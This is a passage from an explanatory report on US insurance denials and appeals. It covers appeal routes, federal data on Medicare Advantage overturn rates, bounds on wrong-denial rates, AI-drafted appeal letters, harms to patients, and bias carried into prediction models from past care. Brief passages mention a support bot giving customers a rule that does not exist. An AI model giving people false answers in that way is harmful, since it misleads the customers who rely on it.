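In an internal appeal, someone at the insurer who did not make the original decision reconsiders it. In an external review, a body independent of the insurer reviews the denial. Patients in the United States should check their denial notice for the deadlines that apply to them.

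| Decision | Time to appeal | Who decides first, and how fast | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage plan refuses care in advance | 65 days | The plan, in 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | An independent reviewer receives the case automatically |
| Medicare Advantage plan ends a stay | Until noon on the day before coverage ends | A Quality Improvement Organization, usually by the day coverage ends | The same organization reconsiders, if the patient asks |
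| Employer or individual plan refuses care in advance | 180 days | The plan, usually in 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | External review, if the patient asks within four months |
| Medicaid managed care plan refuses care | 60 days | The plan, in 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | A state hearing, if the patient asks within 90 to 120 days, depending on the state |

A case is generally urgent if the normal wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery.

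The appeal should answer the reason given in the denial notice, with medical records and preferably a letter from the treating doctor. For external review of a private plan's decision, *Independent Review Organization and Proton Therapy* (Brooks, Sio and colleagues, 2025) lists an appeal letter, the records, signed consent forms and, often, the insurer's final denial letter. A doctor appealing for a patient also needs the patient's written authorization. Reaching the outside reviewer can take up to 33 days in a routine case, but only 7 to 10 days if the case is urgent from the start. The reviewer is a practicing doctor in a relevant specialty with no stake in the outcome. The patient pays nothing, and the plan must follow the decision.

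Brooks and colleagues collected external reviews of denials for proton therapy, an expensive form of radiation treatment for cancer, in California, New York and Washington. Reviewers overturned 251 of the 654 denials in their table, or 38%. Brooks and colleagues report an average overturn rate of 42.1%, which matches an average across 11 cancer groups that counts small groups as much as large ones. Patients normally reach external review only after losing an internal appeal, so for this treatment an insurer's second refusal did not reliably show that the first was right. Results varied widely by disease. Patients won 11 of 13 cases of sarcoma, a cancer of bone or soft tissue, but only 22 of 133 cases of prostate cancer.

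### The fast appeal when a stay is ending

The hip patient from the first section has much less time to appeal if her plan decides to stop paying while she is in the nursing facility. She should receive notice at least two days before coverage ends. She or her family can then call the Quality Improvement Organization, an independent contractor that reviews care for Medicare. The plan must explain its decision in detail and supply its records, and the family can add a statement from her doctor or therapist. Going by the dates Glennette Kell alleges in the nH Predict lawsuit, Kell learned of a notice on September 14 and would have had until noon on September 15 to challenge it.

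If the organization sides with the plan, the patient can ask the organization to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*. A patient who misses the noon deadline can still appeal, but may have to pay for days in the facility during the appeal.

A patient who wins an appeal may soon have to appeal again. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth asks for updated records as soon as a patient wins, which lets it start the process of ending coverage again. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that nursing facilities submit an average of two to four further requests during each stay to keep coverage going. Any of these can lead to another denial and appeal. LeadingAge represents care providers, who have a financial interest in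 longer stays.

No public figures show how often patients win an appeal and then receive a second notice. In a July letter for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare for that number, along with the total number of notices, appeals and successful appeals since 2023.

### Complaints to regulators

A patient can also complain to the agency that oversees her type of cover, listed in the first section. A regulator may press the insurer to reconsider the denial, and similar complaints from many patients can prompt an investigation. But a complaint does not extend the deadline for an appeal, so a patient who has time for only one should file the appeal. For home and motor claims, which usually have no external review, a complaint to the state insurance department may be the only free option outside the company.

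### After a support ticket closes

A customer whose support ticket closes without a solution usually has no right of appeal, and the company rarely has to meet a deadline. The customer can open a new ticket, which may go to the same bot, or ask for a supervisor if the company offers one.

Some customers can seek help outside the company. In the United States, a person who paid by credit card for goods that never arrived generally has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to dispute it with the card issuer. The issuer will want the order details and any messages from the seller. A dispute could recover the price of the missing parcel, but it would not help someone locked out of an account or given false instructions. A small-claims court can hear a wider range of disputes, if the sum is worth the effort.

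Because customer support has no appeals, it also has no overturn rate. The closest equivalent is the number of customers who come back with the same problem. In the earlier example, 70 of the bot's 600 customers returned within a week, so it had failed at least 70 of them, or about 12%. It had actually failed 33%, but most of those customers never came back.

### Why few people appeal

Medicare Advantage members and their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied prior authorization requests in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The share ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

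Part of the explanation is that insurance is hard to understand. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) cites a KFF survey in which a quarter of insured adults said they had difficulty with specific terms their insurer used. Denials accounted for nearly a third of calls to the Medicare Rights Center's helpline last year. The center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* describes callers who don't know how to begin and others who can't wait for an answer. People who call a helpline are already looking for a remedy, so the calls probably understate how many people accept a denial.

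Waiting for an appeal is a particular problem for hospital patients. Appeals over admission to a skilled nursing facility took about six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more. A family may reasonably accept home care rather than keep the patient in the hospital another week to appeal.

Patients already in a facility risk a large bill if they stay during an appeal and lose, and McKnight's Long-Term Care News reports that this discourages appeals. At the monthly price that Gene Lokken's estate reports, two more weeks would cost about $6,000.

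Doctors could appeal for their patients, but they have limited time too. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) cites a 2023 American Medical Association survey, which found that physicians spent an average of 14 hours a week on prior authorization paperwork and that 80% said the requirements had led patients to abandon treatment. Some of those patients may have given up before getting a decision. Brooks and colleagues think hospitals underuse external review because staff don't know about it, are unfamiliar with the law, or have nobody to prepare the files.

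These sources support several explanations but do not show which is most common. It would help to ask a random sample of people with recent denials what they knew, what their doctor advised and what they did next.

### The inspector general's 2026 reports

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for skilled nursing care made in June 2024 to 19 Medicare Advantage companies, which covered 86% of all members. A companion HHS OIG report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, examined the other two kinds of facility. The table combines their results with figures from KFF and from Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

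| Type of facility | Requests denied | Requests denied by naviHealth | Denials appealed | Appeals that overturned the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 14% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 68% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 65% | 73% | 36% | 36% |

naviHealth processed half of the skilled nursing requests. Its denial rate of 14% compares with 11% where companies reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's skilled nursing denials, the plans overturned 97%.

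Healthcare Dive attributes the high overturn rate for skilled nursing largely to UnitedHealth, which received 42% of the appeals and reversed 99.7% of those denials. But the overall rate was 95%, so the other companies together also had a high rate and must have reversed about 92% of theirs.

Companies' initial denial rates varied much more. For skilled nursing, they ranged from 0.4% to 23%. For-profit plans denied 13% of these requests and nonprofit plans 8%. Plans denied 40% of requests for people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. LeadingAge says some insurers defended this difference by arguing that residents could receive therapy where they lived, or were too impaired for daily therapy. Those reasons could be valid for particular residents, but they don't explain why naviHealth denied residents' requests nearly 50% more often than other reviewers did,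 as the senators' letter notes.

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, replied that many denials result from missing or incorrect paperwork and that post-acute care is notoriously wasteful. It cited an earlier inspector general finding that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary (Snowbeck, 2026, *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*). That finding is a reason not to treat a high denial rate as proof of wrongful denials, and the inspector general's office agrees that it cannot tell from its data which denials were inappropriate.

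### The range of possible error

Appeal figures can still set limits on how many denials were wrong. Suppose patients appeal 180 of 1,000 denials of skilled nursing care, and the plans overturn 171 and uphold nine. If every appeal reaches the right answer, at least 171 of the 1,000 denials (17%) were wrong. If all 820 denials that nobody appealed were also wrong, the total would be 991 (99%).

In general, if a is the share of denials that patients appeal and o is the share of appeals that succeed, the share of wrong denials w satisfies

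a·o ≤ w ≤ 1 − a·(1 − o)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appeals. A higher overturn rate raises both limits but does not narrow the gap. Only more appeals, or some other check on the unappealed denials, can narrow it.

| Denials | Minimum share wrong | Maximum share wrong | Minimum wrong denials per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 17% | 99% | 2.1 |
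| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 13% | 82% | 7.2 |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 13% | 77% | 8.4 |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 9% | 98% | 0.7 |

Skilled nursing has by far the highest overturn rate, but appeals reveal three to four times as many wrong denials per 100 requests for the other two kinds of facility (last column), because insurers deny a much larger share of those requests. A regulator that looked only at overturn rates would wrongly start with skilled nursing.

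### The "90% error rate"

The same limits apply to the best-known statistic about nH Predict. The patients suing UnitedHealth say the company knows the tool has a 90% error rate. They base this on an allegation in their complaint, made "upon information and belief," that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

If both figures were right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate could be as low as 0.18%, if only the 18 reversed denials were wrong, or as high as 99.98%, if only the two upheld on appeal were right. Rates of 1% and 90% both fall within that range. Concluding that 90% of all denials were wrong requires assuming that the 9,980 patients who did not appeal had cases just as strong as the 20 who did.

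The 0.2% figure is also wrong for these patients because the complaint takes it from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act Marketplace plans in 2021, not Medicare Advantage plans. Using the inspector general's figures for skilled nursing raises the minimum to 17%. That is far more damaging to insurers than 0.18%, and it has much better support than the 90% figure. But the inspector general studied requests for admission, while several of the plaintiffs lost coverage during a stay. Appeals against those decisions follow the separate fast route and could have a different success rate.

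nH Predict also makes predictions for patients who never receive a denial, so even a reliable rate of wrong denials would not be its error rate.

### Why appealed denials are not typical

Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. A hospital will appeal when it has a clear scan and a detailed therapy record, but it may not when the patient barely meets the criteria. The denials that nobody appealed would therefore probably have had a success rate below 95% if they had been appealed. However, a confused patient with no family nearby may have a strong case and still not appeal, which would have the opposite effect. We can't tell from the appeal figures which effect is larger.

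Insurers may also reverse denials that they still think were right. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there can lower the plan's star rating, Medicare's public score for quality. KFF suggests that a plan that expects few appeals may prefer to grant the ones it receives. Another explanation, which KFF attributes to the inspector general, is that the prospect of outside review makes plans look at appeals more carefully. Both explanations fit KFF's figures for 2025, in which large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal Marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review.

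Another reason appeals succeed is that they include new documents. Suppose a hospital's request leaves out the therapist's assessment, the insurer refuses, and the hospital sends the missing page with its appeal. The insurer was right to ask for the page, even though the patient was entitled to the care all along. The statistics record this case the same way as one where the reviewer ignored a page already in the file. If a third of successful skilled nursing appeals depended on new documents, the proven minimum of wrong decisions would fall from 17% to 11%.

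Insurers can best settle this point because they know what each file contained on the day of the denial. AHIP objects that the inspector general did not consider why plans denied care. In Healthcare Brew's *Medicare Advantage organizations denying long-term rehab care at high rates*, KFF's Jeannie Fuglesten Biniek says that plans don't typically publicize their reasons and that she "would love" to have the data.

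Denials upheld on appeal can also be wrong, which would raise the minimum estimate of errors. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) found that plans overturned 75% of their own appealed denials from 2014 to 2016, and that independent reviewers then overturned some of the denials the plans had upheld.

### The 2022 review of a random sample

Reviewing a random sample of denials gives a better estimate of error than appeals do. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) used this method. Investigators sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest companies issued in the first week of June 2019, then removed three ineligible cases. Coding experts checked all 247 remaining files, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them.

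They estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the 247 cases had been a simple random sample, the true share would probably lie between 9% and 17%. Even with so few cases, that range is much narrower than any in the table above. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* gives the projected total as 1,631 of nearly 12,300 denials that week, or about 85,000 a year if every week were the same.

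Some of these denials applied requirements that Medicare does not have, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. In others, the insurer said the file lacked documents, but reviewers found the existing records sufficient. These cases weaken AHIP's argument about paperwork but do not refute it, because other files may have been incomplete. The inspector general also found that 18% of denied payment requests, for care that patients had already received, met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules. Most of those denials came from human error, such as overlooking a document, or from software that was not programmed or updated correctly.

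About 87% of the denied prior authorization requests in the sample did not meet Medicare's rules. By this measure, about 13% of the denials were wrong, far below a 90% error rate. But appeals caught only some of the mistakes. In 2018, Medicare Advantage companies denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal. That is less than 6%, under half the error rate in the sample.

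The 13% covers all kinds of service, so the rate for skilled nursing alone may differ. It also predates a federal rule, in force since January 2024, that limits insurers' use of criteria stricter than Medicare's. LeadingAge reports that the inspector general plans a new review of case files for post-acute care. That review could replace the range of 17% to 99% with a usable estimate.

### National totals

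In 2024, the latest year with complete totals, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of those denials and left more than 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers overturned about 380,000 of the appealed denials (80.7%), some only in part, as when a plan that had approved 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions agrees to 12.

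KFF's newer figures, which insurers had to post on their websites for the first time this year, put the 2025 denial rate for standard requests at 12% in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% in the federal Marketplace. These figures cover only the largest insurers, and KFF weighted them by membership because insurers did not have to publish the number of requests. Comparing them with earlier figures therefore doesn't show that Medicare Advantage denials rose by half in a year, or that the fall in the overturn rate from 81% to 67% reflects better decisions.

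Weighting matters because insurers that require authorization for more services tend to deny a smaller share of requests. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. UnitedHealth's denial rate was about three times Elevance's, but both issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

### What the data leave out about AI

None of these figures shows whether software contributed to a denial. An overturned denial may have started with a software prediction, a fixed rule, a nurse's mistake or a missing fax. LeadingAge argues that naviHealth's 97% overturn rate shows that its "algorithm or AI tools" get decisions wrong. But that rate covers the contractor's appealed denials, and naviHealth also employs coordinators and doctors.

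The denials in the inspector general's data from June 2024 may not have involved nH Predict. UnitedHealth says naviHealth's coordinators stopped using the tool in prior authorization in May 2023.

The new data also allow a rough version of the test suggested earlier, of whether skilled nursing denials fell after that date compared with denials for the other two kinds of facility.

| UnitedHealth's denial rate | 2022 | June 2024 |
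|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 71.4% | 66% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 83.7% | 71% |

The denial rate for skilled nursing stayed about the same, while the other two rates fell. This is modest evidence that the tool was not the main cause of the higher rate in prior authorization. It doesn't cover decisions to end a stay, where UnitedHealth still uses the prediction to plan reviews. The comparison is also crude because it sets one month against a full year, spans the rule changes of 2023 and 2024, and depends on the company's account of when it stopped using the tool for prior authorization.

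The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which remains open. An update is due on December 7, 2026. Those records would identify the contractor but not the software. A useful record would also include which program handled the request, what it recommended and whether the reviewer saw the recommendation. Analysts could then draw random samples of denials made with and without each tool and compare how many were wrong.

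Congress is considering a partial remedy, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act. As introduced in 2025, the bill would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Henry writes in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* that the House Ways and Means Committee approved a 2026 version in July. But if a doctor signs every denial, a plan might report that it denied no requests using technology.

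### Appeals written by AI

Language models can already do some of the work that discourages people from appealing. A patient can upload a denial notice and ask for a plain explanation and a draft appeal letter, and a doctor's office can use one to draft an appeal from the medical record.

The best available test concerns first requests rather than appeals. Awan and Raza had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write prior authorization letters for the same 45 invented cases from five medical specialties. They scored the 135 letters out of 12 for accuracy, the medical argument, the record of earlier treatments, the response to likely objections, completeness and tone. Average scores ranged from 11.69 to 11.98, and they found no invented clinical facts.

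The letters were weaker on administrative details, which the main score largely ignored. They often lacked billing codes, a request for a specific length of authorization, or an adequate follow-up plan. An insurer's software may use codes to route a request before anyone reads the argument, and an incomplete form can lead to a refusal on its own. A program could fill in most of these fields from the patient's record, so the omissions are easier to fix than a poor medical argument.

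The near-perfect scores don't show that the letters would succeed. No insurer ruled on them, and they weren't compared with letters by doctors. Every model also received a tidy, complete history, while a real chart may be long, contradictory or missing the result that matters. The models did not see the insurers' criteria, which was realistic for a first request. An appeal is easier in that the denial notice should give a reason to answer, but harder in that the insurer has already found the first request inadequate.

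Brooks and colleagues found that proton therapy appeals that succeeded with external reviewers tended to cite guidelines and published studies and to include a letter specific to the patient. A language model can assemble this material quickly, but someone must check that each study exists and applies to the patient, since a false citation could discredit a good case. The stronger letters may also have come from hospitals with stronger cases, so copying the letters' style may not produce the same results.

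A well-written letter doesn't help a patient who misses the deadline or sends it to the wrong place. If she has a day to contest the end of a nursing stay, a chatbot would be most useful if it gave her the Quality Improvement Organization's phone number and told her to call before noon. If she spent the afternoon using it to polish a letter to the insurer, she could lose the chance for a fast appeal.

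If AI makes appeals much more common, appeal figures will become more informative. Suppose patients appealed half of all skilled nursing denials and the success rate fell to 70% as weaker cases came in. The possible share of wrong denials would narrow from 17–99% to 35–85%. Insurers could then cite the lower overturn rate as improvement, even though the proven minimum share of wrong denials had doubled.

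A hospital could test whether the tools help patients by offering AI drafting of appeals for a random half of its denials and handling the rest as usual. It should compare how many denials in each group it appeals before the deadline, how many of those appeals it wins, and how soon patients receive care. The success rate per appeal would be misleading, because a tool that helps people with less certain cases to appeal could lower that rate while getting more patients the care they are owed.

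## Harms to patients, policyholders and customers

A patient who wins an appeal gets her care paid for, but her illness may have worsened during the weeks she waited. Homeowners and bank customers can also lose time and money before anyone corrects a mistake. The evidence for these harms ranges from measured effects to untested allegations, and very little of it compares decisions made with software to those made without it.

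Automation sometimes causes a harm, such as when a support bot gives a customer a rule that doesn't exist. It can also increase a harm by reducing what it costs a company to refuse many more claims under an existing company policy. In other cases, the harm comes from the policy itself, which the software applies just as staff would have.

| Harm | Strongest evidence | Part played by automation |
|---|---|---|
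| Delayed treatment and worse illness | Measured in studies, mostly small | Not tested |
| Extra hospital days while waiting for rehabilitation | Found by an official body | Not tested |
| Abandoned treatment | Reported in a survey of doctors | Not tested |
| Medical bills and debt | Reported in a survey of patients; larger losses alleged in lawsuits | Probably enlarges it for small claims |
| More denials for providers who treat poorer patients | Measured in claims data | Unknown, but models could prolong it |
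| Further damage to a home during a delay | Alleged in a lawsuit | Disputed |
| False answers from a support bot | Documented in individual cases | Causes it |
| Late fees and lost time in support loops | Complaints to an official body | Causes some of it |

### Delayed and abandoned treatment

*Adverse effects of health plan prior authorization on clinical effectiveness* (Murphy et al., 2026), a systematic review in The American Journal of Medicine, provides the broadest evidence on patients' health. It covers 25 US studies of harm from prior authorization, which linked the practice to delays, worsening disease, preventable hospital admissions, longer hospital stays and, in cancer, fewer patients surviving without the disease returning.

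Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) reports that eleven of the studies concerned psychiatric illness or addiction and linked authorization rules to interrupted treatment and more relapses. Patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, faced a higher risk of stroke or bleeding when insurers restricted their access to blood thinners. Patients who needed approval for antibiotics to take at home stayed in the hospital longer. Among cancer patients, even a delay of one to three weeks in starting recommended treatment was associated with worse control of the disease and lower survival.

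Most of these studies were small and looked back at existing records, so the patients who waited may have differed from those who didn't. For example, insurers tend to require authorization for newer and more expensive treatments, and doctors may order those for cancers that are harder to treat. These patients would do worse on average even without a delay. The review looked only for harms, so it can't show how many patients prior authorization protected from useless or dangerous care. Its researchers work for a hospital system, which loses money when insurers refuse to pay. They acknowledge that a few retrospective studies can't adequately measure the harm.

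Studies of insurers that dropped a requirement provide better evidence. *Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions* (2020) examined use of an opioid addiction drug in Medicare. Removing prior authorization was associated with more use of the drug and better outcomes, and lower use was associated with more hospital admissions and emergency visits. The study did not measure deaths. Its results suggest that the requirement itself did harm, perhaps because patients who are ready to start addiction treatment may not return if they have to wait. Replacing the reviewer with a program would help these patients only if they got an answer before leaving the clinic.

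The cancer results also help in judging the delays that the rules allow. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, according to AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organization. If a plan takes the full seven days to refuse a standard request and then 30 days to reverse itself on appeal, the patient waits more than five weeks, even if her doctor appeals the same day. An urgent request and appeal could take six days. Whether the doctor marks a request as urgent may therefore affect the wait more than the speed of the insurer's software does.

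The inspector general's 2026 reports describe similar risks for patients leaving the hospital. Henry quotes their warning that brain injury patients who wait longer for a rehabilitation hospital tend to regain less function and need more care later. Extra days in an acute hospital also expose patients to infections and falls. The reports documented the delays but relied on earlier research for the effects, and did not track how many of the patients suffered them.

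Doctors report harm much more often than studies have measured it. In an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of 1,000 practicing physicians, published in May 2026, 95% said prior authorization delays necessary care, 79% said patients abandon treatment because of it, and 26% said it had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients, such as a hospital admission, permanent impairment or death.

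Doctors have a stake in the answers. They reported that they and their staff spend 13 hours a week on authorization, and the AMA campaigns to reduce it. The 26% is also a share of doctors, not patients. At the reported average of 40 requests a week, 1,000 doctors would make about two million requests in a 50-week year. If each of the 260 doctors had seen one serious event that year, the rate would be about one in 7,700 requests. If each had seen ten, it would be ten times higher. The survey doesn't show how many events each doctor saw, but it does show that many doctors believe they have seen patients seriously harmed.

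Some harm may also result when doctors don't challenge refusals. Becker's ASC's *Denials, delays and burdens keep growing* (2026) reports that only 31% of doctors said they always appeal. Henry's *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises* reports that 61% said prior authorization at least sometimes destabilizes a patient whose condition had been under control.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of AI. In the AMA survey, 74% of doctors said denials had increased over five years, and about 60% worried that AI might increase them further. Healthcare Dive reports that providers have seen claim denials rise as insurers adopted algorithms. But insurers also changed their policies and services over the same period, so the timing alone doesn't show that algorithms caused the rise.

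An insurer with a cut-off like eviCore's could use its own records to test part of the question. If the cut-off were 75%, a request scoring 76% would be approved at once and one scoring 74% would wait for a reviewer, though the two patients would probably be about equally ill. If patients just below the cut-off later went to the hospital more often than those just above it, the review and any resulting denials would be the likely cause. The comparison would apply only to borderline requests, but it would measure patients' health directly. Pamela Johnson, senior author of the Murphy review, points out that health plans already hold the long-term claims data needed to study outcomes.

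### Bills, debt and avoided care

When an insurer refuses to pay after treatment, the immediate harm is usually financial. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults under 65 between July and October 2025. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* (2026) reports that 21% said they or a family member had been denied coverage in the past year.

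| Reported consequence | Care refused in advance | Claim refused after care |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the household more money | 30% | Nearly 70% |
| Delayed care | 41% | 30% |
| Made a health problem worse | 28% | 20% |

Among people whose claims were refused, 43% said the refusal had left them with medical debt they were still paying off. More than half of those affected had an original bill of at least $1,000.

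The survey represents 130.6 million people, according to Medical Economics' *Doctor's orders aren't enough* (2026). Since 13% reported a refusal in advance, and 28% of those said a health problem got worse, about 4.8 million adults would report worsening health after such a refusal. By the same calculation, about 4.5 million would report continuing debt from a refused claim.

Both totals are rough. Only about 600 respondents had been refused in advance, so sampling error alone could move the 28% by about four points either way. Two adults in one household could also report the same refusal. Patients can't know how their illness would have developed with prompt treatment, though they are more likely to know whether they owe money. The answers were not checked with doctors or insurers, and the published results do not show which denials involved software.

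The accompanying focus groups, with 45 people, help explain how a refusal can do more damage than the original bill. Some patients said that while they were still appealing, their doctor's office or hospital had threatened to send the bill to a debt collector. Oscar, a man in his thirties, paid for his lab tests because he feared for his credit record. After an insurer refused to pay for tests, Mary, a woman in her twenties, expected another refusal. She stopped seeking care for an unresolved problem, so in claims data she would look like a patient who needed no further care.

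Lawsuits describe much larger individual losses, such as the roughly $150,000 that Gene Lokken's estate says his care cost after UnitedHealth stopped paying. Policyholders can also lose money while an insurer is deciding a claim. In Huskey v. State Farm, the homeowners allege that slow handling caused further damage to their homes. Courts have not found that a program caused either loss.

Automation probably adds more review to small claims than to large ones, because insurers already had reason to review expensive care by hand. Doctors in an insurer's network may have to absorb some of the losses from denied small claims, but a patient who sees a doctor outside the network, or who pays a bill without knowing she could object, may bear the cost herself.

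### Safety-net doctors and hospitals

Denials also fall unevenly on the doctors and hospitals that treat poorer patients. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, analyzed 234 million claims from 2019, worth $34.2 billion at Medicare prices. They classed clinicians as "safety-net" if they were in the top fifth by the share of their Medicare patients who also had Medicaid. For hospitals, they used a similar measure of how many Medicaid patients each treats.

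The table gives denials as a share of the value of the claims.

| Type of claim | Denied at first, safety-net | Denied at first, others | Never paid, safety-net | Never paid, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' and other clinicians' services | 13.6% | 9.2% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Hospital stays | 18.3% | 14.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Hospital outpatient care | 13.3% | 12.9% | 5.6% | 6.3% |

For every $1 million of clinicians' services, safety-net providers ultimately lost $73,000 to denials, while others lost $45,000. Safety-net clinicians recovered 46.2% of what insurers first denied, compared with 51.3% for others. Had they recovered the same share, they would still have lost about $66,000 per million, so most of the gap comes from insurers' initial denials. In outpatient care, by contrast, safety-net hospitals recovered more of their denied claims and lost slightly less than other hospitals.

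Safety-net providers have more Medicaid patients, which could explain part of the difference, because Medicaid plans denied 15.1% of clinicians' claims, about twice commercial insurers' 7.8%. When Weinreb and Landon adjusted for the mix of insurers, the gap for clinicians narrowed somewhat and the gaps for hospitals barely changed.

They suggest several explanations for what remains. Safety-net providers may have fewer billing staff, and so make more paperwork errors and contest fewer denials. These providers may also lack the bargaining power to negotiate generous appeal deadlines or exemptions from review. Their patients gain and lose Medicaid more often, which leaves insurers with outdated coverage records. Or these providers may bill more aggressively or deliver more low-value care. The data don't include reasons for the denials, so the study can't determine how much each explanation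 contributes.

A program that finds missing codes before a clinic submits its bills could reduce paperwork denials, but only if the clinic can afford it. If wealthier hospitals buy such tools first, the gap between them and poorer clinics will grow. Software can do little about an appeal deadline in a contract the clinic had no power to negotiate.

Patients may not owe the money that a hospital fails to collect, so the harm to them is often indirect. A clinic with less revenue may hire fewer nurses or stop accepting some insurance. Weinreb and Landon cite research suggesting that higher denial rates discourage doctors from taking Medicaid patients, beyond the effect of the program's low payments.

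The claims date from 2019, before insurers adopted language models, though many already used fixed rules and predictive tools. The study shows that denial rates were unequal before the current generation of AI. It did not record which claims software had handled, so it cannot show how much older software contributed to the inequality.

### How models carry old inequities forward

Earlier differences in care can pass into a new model through its training data. Suppose two groups of patients had the same injury and needed 20 days of rehabilitation. The first group received 20 days, but the second received only 14 because their insurers stopped paying early or they couldn't afford their share of the cost. A model trained on these records to predict days of care will learn to predict 20 days for the first group and 14 for the second if the data include a clue to the group, such as zip code.

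The model's predictions will match past records almost perfectly. If an insurer then plans coverage around them, new patients in the second group will also leave after 14 days, which will make the model look accurate again. If a patient needed an amount of care n and fell short of it by s, she received n − s. A model trained only on care received learns to predict n − s, and more data of the same kind will not reveal n.

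Removing the zip code would not solve the problem. If the groups were the same size and nothing else distinguished them, the model would predict 17 days for everyone. The second group would still be short, by three days, and the first group would now be three days short too.

Past spending has the same problem as past days of care, since an insurer may have spent little on a patient because she was healthy or because she couldn't get an appointment. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, who evaluated their own company's authorization software, cite 2019 research by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on racial bias in an algorithm for managing patients' health. They use it to illustrate how a model that performs well overall can treat groups unequally when its designers choose a poor stand-in for what they want to measure.

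Past denials can mislead a model in a similar way. A model trained on the 2019 claims could give safety-net clinics lower scores because insurers rejected more of their claims. The lower scores would be partly justified if the extra denials were for low-value care. But if insurers denied more claims because the clinics had weak bargaining power, the model would treat a clinic's poor contract as evidence about its patients' medical needs. Mello and colleagues add that health records often omit patients' social support, and that training data may predate changes in coverage rules. They expect the resulting errors to fall especially on patients the health system has historically served badly.

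An insurer could reduce the problem by having independent doctors judge what a random sample of patients needed, then training the model on those judgments or at least testing it against them. This costs more than using old decisions, which the insurer already has.

It is unclear how many insurers look for such bias. Nearly 92% of the health insurers in the 2025 state regulators' survey reported having governance principles for AI, according to NAIC, but an insurer can have principles without testing for bias. Insurers also said they test their models for bias, yet Mello and colleagues write that a significant share do not test the tools they use in prior authorization and claims decisions. They don't give a number. LLS, a patient group, told regulators in August 2025 that insurers' testing for bias varies too much and called for consistent standards, according to NAIC's minutes.

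The vendor evaluation by Selvaraj and colleagues compared how often the software disagreed with trained nurses across groups, rather than comparing approval rates, because groups can differ in how often they need a treatment. That choice is reasonable, since equal approval rates for older and younger adults could be a sign of error if one group meets the medical criteria more often.

However, they treated any difference of less than five percentage points as too small to matter, which was generous given that the software's overall error rate was only about 6%. By that standard, error rates of 6% for one group and 10% for another could count as equivalent, although errors would be two-thirds more common in the second group. The gaps they found for sex, age and type of insurance were much smaller, at half a percentage point or less before adjustment.

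Two groups of patients can also have the same combined error rate while one faces more needless delays. Suppose the software makes 60 errors per 1,000 requests in each group. In the first group, 50 are mistaken approvals and 10 are needless referrals to a reviewer. In the second, 10 are mistaken approvals and 50 are needless referrals, so patients in that group wait unnecessarily five times as often.

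The measured error rate was 7.3% for white patients and 6.7% for everyone else, but so few files recorded race that the true gap could have been more than four points in favor of either group. The test also could not detect a bias that the nurses and the software shared. An outside evaluator could address these problems by collecting race directly from patients, reporting the two kinds of error separately and having doctors recheck a sample of the nurses' decisions.

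### False answers and dead ends in customer support

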